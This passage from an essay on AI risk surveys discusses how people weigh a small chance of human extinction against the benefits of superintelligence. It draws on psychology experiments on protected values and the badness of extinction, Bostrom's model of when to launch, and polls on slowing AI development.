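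In a later experiment with a better comparison, some participants tried to think of benefits that would justify half of a list of harms and left the other half alone. Refusals to trade fell from 48% to 34% for the harms they had thought about and stayed at about 47% for the rest. Thinking of exceptions changed some minds, but only about the harms considered. The instructions suggested that such benefits might exist, so some people may have changed their answers to please the researchers.

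In 20 of the 33 cases where someone with a protected value thought of an exception to it, they would give up some of what they valued to save more of it, such as one species to save several. They named a different kind of benefit in only nine cases. If people think about extinction in the same way, they may more readily accept an AI that lowers the total risk of extinction than one that makes them rich.

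The most relevant experiment varied the probability of harm. Forty-nine people imagined being officials who decide whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible benefits ranged from higher profits for American farmers to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The possible harms ranged from one stomach ache per million people who ate the wheat to the extinction of several wild species. Baron and Leshner counted people as having a protected value in a given case if they said the wheat was acceptable only without any harm, or not even then. When the benefit was certain, approval was as follows:

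| Chance of the harm | Cases without a protected value | Cases with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

In 43% of the cases where people rejected any harm in principle, they still approved the wheat when the chance of harm was one in ten million. Many refusals were therefore less absolute than they sounded, though most held even at that risk. Some people probably treated one in ten million as zero.

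The method also made answers look more orderly than they might have been. Participants saw 16 combinations of probabilities on one screen, and the program made them redo any answer that rated a worse option above a better one. Even careless answers would therefore tend to fall as the risk rose. This probably can't explain a drop from 43% to 8%, but showing each person every risk level is a weaker test than showing different people one level each.

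In the last experiment, 52 people judged harms such as the loss of an animal species. Those with protected values again accepted more of the risks when the harm was less likely, and also when it was smaller. When a protected value was at stake, people who stated their principles first accepted 18% of the risks, compared with 36% for people who judged the risks first. A survey that opens by asking whether anyone may ever risk humanity's survival would therefore probably lead more people to reject the trades it offers later.

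Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held." That seems fair for rabbits, forests and wheat, but their participants were mostly students, each experiment had about 50 people, and no harm came close to the death of everyone. The results are a good reason to doubt that everyone who says "never" about extinction would refuse a trade with a one-in-a-billion risk of it, but they don't show how many would accept.

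### How bad people think extinction is

People may also refuse a low risk because they think extinction is vastly worse than other disasters. Philosophers disagree about this. Some think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, so nothing bad would happen if everyone freely decided not to have children and the last generation lived well. Others think the loss of the future is a further harm, and possibly a much larger one, because it prevents later lives, art, science and other achievements. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable. A third group thinks it would be better if there were no people, because life contains so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to nature, though nearly all of them oppose killing anyone to bring this about.

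A person who holds the second view can reject even a tiny risk on the basis of a calculation, without holding any protected value, though the refusal may look like an absolute rule. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, cite an estimate by Bostrom, which he calls conservative, that the future could contain at least 10^16 human lives, more than a million times the number of people alive today. By the earlier calculation, someone who counted all those lives equally would refuse any risk above about one in a million for an AI that doubled the remaining years of only the people alive today.

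Schubert and colleagues tested which view ordinary people hold. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as second, and one that kills everyone as the worst. The researchers then asked these participants which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Those who choose the second difference treat extinction as uniquely bad, because only extinction rules out a recovery.

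Random groups read different versions. One replaced people with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility, to reduce sympathy for the victims. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term future. The fourth described a future without war, crime or depression that would last a very long time unless everyone died. The percentages show how many found extinction uniquely bad:

| Version | British adults (1,251) | American adults (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
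|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Most members of the public did not find extinction uniquely bad until they read about a very good future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook what comes later. The changes from the basic question were clear in both national samples, except that the increase for sterility among Americans was not statistically significant. Part of the very good future's effect may have come from another change in wording, since only that version added that all human knowledge and culture would be lost.

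These answers put a rough limit on how bad most people think extinction is. If each death counts equally, the first difference is the deaths of 80% of humanity, and the second is the deaths of the other 20% plus the loss of the future. Someone who finds the first greater must think losing the future is less bad than the deaths of 60% of people alive, so they see extinction as at most 1.6 times as bad as the deaths alone. In the earlier worked example, that person would accept a risk of up to 24% for 20 more years of life. They would need another reason to refuse a 1% risk, such as disbelief or a protected value. However, the calculation ignores the misery of the survivors, and half of the British participants answered differently after a short reminder.

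The result for the very good future matters for questions like Kruger's, which describe utopia to make the gamble attractive. The good future in the experiment arrives unless everyone dies, whereas in Kruger's scenario it arrives only if people take the risk. But respondents who think humanity could reach such a future another way may conclude that humanity has more to lose. A glowing description of the benefits could therefore make some people more willing to gamble and others less.

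Thinking extinction is uniquely bad is also different from refusing to risk it. The people in the last column of the table might accept a small extinction risk from AI to remove a larger one from a virus. Someone who thinks extinction is no worse than the deaths it involves may still refuse every trade because they think it is wrong to risk killing others.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence that people do not put preventing extinction above everything else. Of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority. But when 251 others ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People can easily agree that an issue matters most when the question mentions no others.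 The rankings are about reducing the risk, though, and someone who gives that a low priority may still think it wrong to cause extinction.

Participants in the same study said how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to be the top priority. The median answer was 30% among Americans and 40% among 143 Chinese participants, although their median estimates of the actual chance were 5% and 15%, respectively. In another experiment with 1,000 Americans, the median threshold was 9.5% when people first considered a risk to a city of one million, compared with 20% otherwise. Estimates of the maximum risk people will accept may shift just as easily if they come from a single threshold question.

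A "yes" can also be misleading, because some people might accept Kruger's gamble without feeling that they were giving anything up. In the first American sample, 7% said that extinction within 100 years would be good and 25% said that it would be neither good nor bad. Researchers should ask respondents how bad they think extinction would be before counting a "yes" as a trade.

### Whether any extinction risk could be acceptable

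People who refuse to accept any probability of extinction could still be right. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued for a duty never to act in ways that destroy the possibility of future human life. Extinction, unlike any other disaster, would leave no survivors to learn from the mistake, compensate the victims and start again. This is a good reason to give extinction great weight, but not infinite weight. People accept a small risk of their own death, which is also irreversible, when they cross the road.

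A better argument for an absolute rule is that people may misjudge when to break it. Baron and Leshner note that some utilitarians favour absolute rules in such cases. Nearly all terrorists think their cause justifies the killing, and nearly all are wrong, so it is better never to commit terrorism even when it seems justified. Heads of AI companies could gain money and fame by believing that their own gamble is a justified exception. A rule that forbids all of them from taking the risk might save more lives than letting each of them calculate whether to take it.

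In a survey, the researcher fixes the odds, so nobody has to trust a company's estimate and this argument is much weaker. A respondent may still apply the rule out of habit, or because they expect someone to use the results to justify a real project. That is a sensible way to vote, but it makes their answer a poor measure of what they would accept if they knew the odds.

The usual objection to an absolute bar is that people accept small risks of death all the time. Baron and Leshner give the example of crossing a street to collect a large cheque, which is weak here because the pedestrian risks mainly their own life. Closer cases are governments keeping nuclear weapons and scientists studying dangerous viruses, both of which probably add to the risk of extinction. Defenders of the bar can reply that people tolerate these things without approving of them, and that most never had a say. Consent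 is a separate problem, but it limits what anyone can infer from everyday behaviour.

A more damaging objection is that almost any action could slightly raise the risk of extinction, including opening a new laboratory or closing one that would have found a vaccine. If every action with a chance of causing extinction is forbidden, a government may have no permissible choice left. Treating extinction as an infinite loss does not solve this, because a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is then as bad as certainty, and the 1% AI risk in the virus example cannot be better than the 10% risk it removes. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues question whether infinite value is a coherent idea.

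One solution is to rank options by extinction risk first and consider everything else only to break ties. Coleman and colleagues mention one such principle, the lexical precautionary principle. In the virus example, it clearly favors building the AI. But it would require humanity to give up a cure for cancer to lower the extinction risk by one in a trillion, and hardly anyone would accept that.

Another option is to forbid only the creation of new risks, which fits Baron and Spranca's view of protected values as rules about actions. Nobody then has to give up the cure to make the world slightly safer, but the rule also forbids the AI that would prevent the virus, so following it leaves everyone ten times as likely to die. Only people who accept that result have an absolute bar, because rejecting it means comparing one risk of extinction with another.

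A third way is to ignore risks below some level, such as one in a billion. This allows ordinary life to go on, but small risks add up. A billion independent actions, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, would together have a 63% chance of causing it. The limit would have to apply to the total risk from all such actions, and someone would have to decide how to divide the allowed risk among them.

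A ban on taking any extinction risk, however small, is therefore hard to defend, except as a rule for people whose judgment nobody should trust. But the argument from daily life supports accepting only risks of about the size people face in daily life. A 1% risk is ten million times as large as a one-in-a-billion risk, so someone can consistently accept the second and refuse the first.

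## What changes when waiting is an option

Kruger does not let his voters choose to wait for better odds, so many will take "no" to mean losing the cures and the long life for good. But a society that turns down superintelligence this year could still build it later, perhaps more safely. Adding that option can change people's answers even if their values stay the same.

### Now, later or never

Suppose a 40-year-old would live to 80 without the AI and to 120 with it. Developers could build it today at a 10% risk of extinction, or in five years at a 2% risk. If they wait, the person lives through those five years and then has a 98% chance of living another 75 years.

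| Option | Extinction risk | Average years left |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10% | 72 |
| Build in five years | 2% | 78.5 |
| Never build | 0% | 40 |

If the only alternative to building now is never building, this person should say yes to building now, because 72 years is more than 40. If building later is also an option, they should choose that. The two answers are consistent, but a researcher would count the person as a supporter of building now in the first survey and an opponent in the second.

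The highest risk they should accept today also depends on the alternative. The break-even risk is 50% if the alternative is never building the AI, but only 1.9% if it is waiting five years. A maximum acceptable risk therefore means little unless the researcher also reports what respondents thought would happen if they refused.

A three-way choice also separates people who say no for different reasons, whom Kruger's vote counts together. Someone who would accept a risk of at most 5% would refuse a 10% risk today but accept 2% in five years, while someone who wants no superintelligence at all would choose "never".

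Some people who choose "later" may keep choosing it. Bostrom warns that people may think "not today" each time the launch date arrives. Even if nobody changes their mind, the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades. A survey should therefore give a date for "later".

### The price of a year's wait

About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so the longer we wait, the more people die before the launch. Suppose that only today's population counts and that a successful AI ends all deaths. The best choice is then the one that leaves the most people alive now still living after the launch.

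If developers build the AI today at a 10% risk, an average of 90% survive. If they wait a year, 99.25% live to see the launch. With *p* as the risk at that point, the two choices are equally good when:

99.25% × (1 − *p*) = 90%

This gives a *p* of about 9.3%, so a one-year wait is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points. The same method works for other starting risks:

| Risk today | Break-even risk after a one-year wait | Longest wait that could be worthwhile |
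|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% | 1.3 years |
| 5% | 4.3% | 6.8 years |
| 10% | 9.3% | 14 years |
| 20% | 19.4% | 30 years |

The last column assumes that waiting removes the risk completely. At a 10% risk, for example, as many people would die during a 14-year wait as the gamble would kill on average. The longer waits in the table are somewhat too long, because people alive today will die at a faster rate as they age.

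Waiting gains little when the risk is small. To justify a year's delay, safety researchers would have to remove about 7% of a 10% risk, but three-quarters of a 1% risk.

Most Australians seem to disagree with this calculation, since 80% of Noetel's respondents supported a ten-year delay that cut the catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%. By the method above, 95% of people on average would survive an immediate launch, but only 92% would survive both the delay and the later launch. But the question, as Noetel reports it, included no benefit that the delay would postpone, so respondents may not have thought about the people who would die waiting. They may also have doubted that AI would end death, or cared about people not yet born. If future lives together count as much as the lives of everyone alive now, and future people lose nothing from the delay, waiting ten years is slightly better.

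Assuming that success ends all deaths also makes the harm from waiting look as large as possible, because anyone who dies during the delay misses an endless life. If the AI added only 20 years to each life, they would miss far less, and a smaller cut in risk would justify the delay.

### Bostrom's model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also calculates how long it is worth waiting, counting only the interests of people who already exist (which is what a "person-affecting view" means here). His basic calculation puts the limit on acceptable risk at 97%, or 33% if success adds only 20 years of life, but these limits apply only when the choice is now or never. His timing model still assumes that success raises average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400 and that failure kills everyone immediately, but it allows the risk to fall while people wait.

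Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, while other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. The surgery comparison handles consent poorly but suits the question of timing well. The patient can have the operation now, or wait for a more skilful surgeon and perhaps die first. A patient who would accept the operation today if it were their only chance may still be wise to postpone it.

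Bostrom's formula for the best wait is:

wait = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)]

Here *p* is the risk today, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it (0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth each year). The yearly death rate is *m* before the AI (2.5%) and *n* after it (0.07%). If the formula gives zero or less, developers should launch at once. Some of his results are:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
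|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly falls in risk are proportional, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk to 18%. Long waits are best when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, people die during the wait while the risk barely drops.

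The best wait also depends on what people are assumed to value. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, it is eight months. If people give less weight to later years, at a discount rate of 3%, it rises to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, the best choice is to launch immediately. If, in addition, each extra year is worth a little less than the one before, the best wait is 1.1 years.

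Bostrom's death rate makes short waits look worse than they are. He gives everyone the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year, which produces the right average lifespan but more than three times the actual number of deaths. At Kruger's 10% risk, falling by a tenth each year, the best choice under Bostrom's formula is to launch at once. With a death rate of 0.75% instead of 2.5%, the best choice is to wait almost five years.

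His more detailed models divide the wait into the time before developers can build the AI and a pause between building it and releasing it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study the real thing and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." If researchers can also test the system, they do better to choose the launch date based on the results than to fix it in advance.

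Someone might want developers to finish superintelligence but keep it locked away until it passes safety tests. Voters in Kruger's survey cannot express this preference because the question is only about whether to "build" it.

### Objections to the model

When Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, several readers objected that people alive today care about more than their own years of life, and also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. One reader argued that the premises settle the answer, because if humanity may gamble almost anything on immortality for the present generation, and only AI can provide it, then humanity should obviously gamble on AI.

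Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is the whole truth, but he thinks it is worth working out what each part of a complicated ethics implies. He added that governments act more as if they were serving their present citizens than all possible future people. Another reader cited falling birth rates as a sign that most people care mainly about those already alive.

The experiments by Schubert and colleagues lend some support to both sides. Most people did not find extinction uniquely bad at first, but many more did after a reminder of the long-term future. Bostrom's model may describe many respondents' first reaction fairly well, but it is a poor guide to what they would want after more thought.

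Readers also complained that the paper neglects other ways to live longer, such as medical advances that do not need superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that these would justify longer waits. He calculates that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would carry a smaller risk of death than a ten-year delay does now. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. This is a serious gap because the whole case for hurrying depends on how many people would die in the meantime.

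Another objection is that AI could go wrong in ways worse than death, for example by letting a few powerful people dominate everyone else forever. Bostrom's model values failure at zero further years of life, so it cannot represent such outcomes. A question about extinction also excludes them, though respondents may still have them in mind.

Häggström describes the paper as an argument for accelerationism, the view that AI development should speed up. That description fits the paper's advice for the years before the system exists, but not its advice to pause before release.

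### If waiting does not make AI safer

In the simple case, if the risk is still 10% after a year, 0.75% of the population has died during the wait and nothing has been gained, so the only sensible choices are "now" and "never". A respondent who chooses "later" must expect the risk to fall or have some other reason to put off the decision.

Waiting could even raise the risk. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) names war and a hardware overhang as possible causes. An overhang arises if computers keep improving while AI development is paused. AI then advances suddenly when the pause ends, leaving people little time to adapt.

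### If rivals build it anyway

Suppose a one-year pause would cut the extinction risk from 10% to 8%, but a careless rival might use the time to build its own AI at a 15% risk. In the simple case, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of the rival doing so is below about one in five.

Bostrom lists several ways a pause could put AI development in more dangerous hands. Companies might continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries, and a national security exemption could shift development to the military. He sees fewer of these dangers when the leading developer pauses alone while still ahead, but such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, and he estimated any current lead at a few months. An international ban could last much longer, though he worries that it might become permanent or require oppressive enforcement.

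Rivals also change what a "yes" means. Someone who thinks that refusing a 10% risk would lead to a 15% risk from a competitor may vote yes even if they don't value the cures or the wealth. They are choosing the smaller of two risks, so their answer doesn't measure how much risk they would accept for a benefit.

### If future people count

Future generations would lose very little from a year's delay, but extinction would prevent them from existing at all. If their lives together are worth 99 times as much as those of everyone alive now, a one-year wait is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to just below 9.993%. Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately leaves this view aside.

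Caring about the future is not always a reason to wait, because humanity could also go extinct for other reasons. McAleese argues that superintelligence could reduce most of these dangers, including threats from synthetic biology, so a delay would leave people exposed to them for longer. If the other dangers total 0.1% a year, a one-year wait is worthwhile only if it cuts a 10% AI risk to about 9.9% or lower. When only people alive today count and everyone wants to escape death, the wait has to cut the risk much further, to 9.3%.

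The same reasoning can justify eventually taking some risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the one-off danger of launching the AI against other dangers that build up during the wait. Its author was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

### What polls say about slowing down

Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to a poll that CBS News published on 18 September 2026. Respondents were optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs, and most feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

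This suggests that many people want an option between going ahead and giving up. But like the polls on a pause, it doesn't measure what probability of extinction they would accept, because "slow" doesn't specify the risk today or the risk after the delay.

Other polls have the same limitation. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. In the same poll, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half considered competing with China highly important.

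Some pollsters have mentioned a downside of going slowly. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, and 23% wanted them to move quickly despite mistakes. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

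Support for caution persists when the question mentions delayed breakthroughs or foreign competition. But respondents may take "breakthroughs" to mean something like a better phone, and someone who would wait a year for that might not wait ten years for a cancer cure. The word "mistakes" also suggests something much milder than extinction.

People can also support both slowing and pausing AI development. In the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third supported both. They may want a pause now and slow development afterwards, or they may like any proposal that sounds careful. We would learn more from a survey that made them choose between now, later and never.

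### What a survey should say about a "no"

A trade-off question should state whether refusal is final. If it is not, the question should say when the next decision will come, what the risk will be by then, what happens to people in the meantime, and whether anyone else can build the AI first. For example:

> If the vote is no, nobody will build the system for ten years. People will go on dying of disease and old age as they do now, while researchers try to make the system safer. Experts agree that the extinction risk will then be 2%, and there will be a new vote. No other company or country can build it before then.

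A researcher could randomly assign respondents to one of three versions of the vote, which differ in what happens if they refuse to build the system today. In one, they can vote again in ten years. In another, nobody ever builds it. In the third, a rival builds it within a year at the same risk. Building today would carry a 10% chance of extinction in all three. Suppose that 40% vote yes when refusal is final and 15% when they can vote again (invented numbers). Then 25 of those 40 percentage points of support for building now would depend on having no second chance.

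Respondents may not believe that rivals will hold back or that the risk will fall, so the survey should ask them afterwards what they think would really happen after a "no".

Researchers could also ask people for the longest delay they would accept to halve a 10% risk. In the simple case, the answer is about seven years. Someone who would wait 50 years may care about future generations, doubt the promised benefits, or think causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them.
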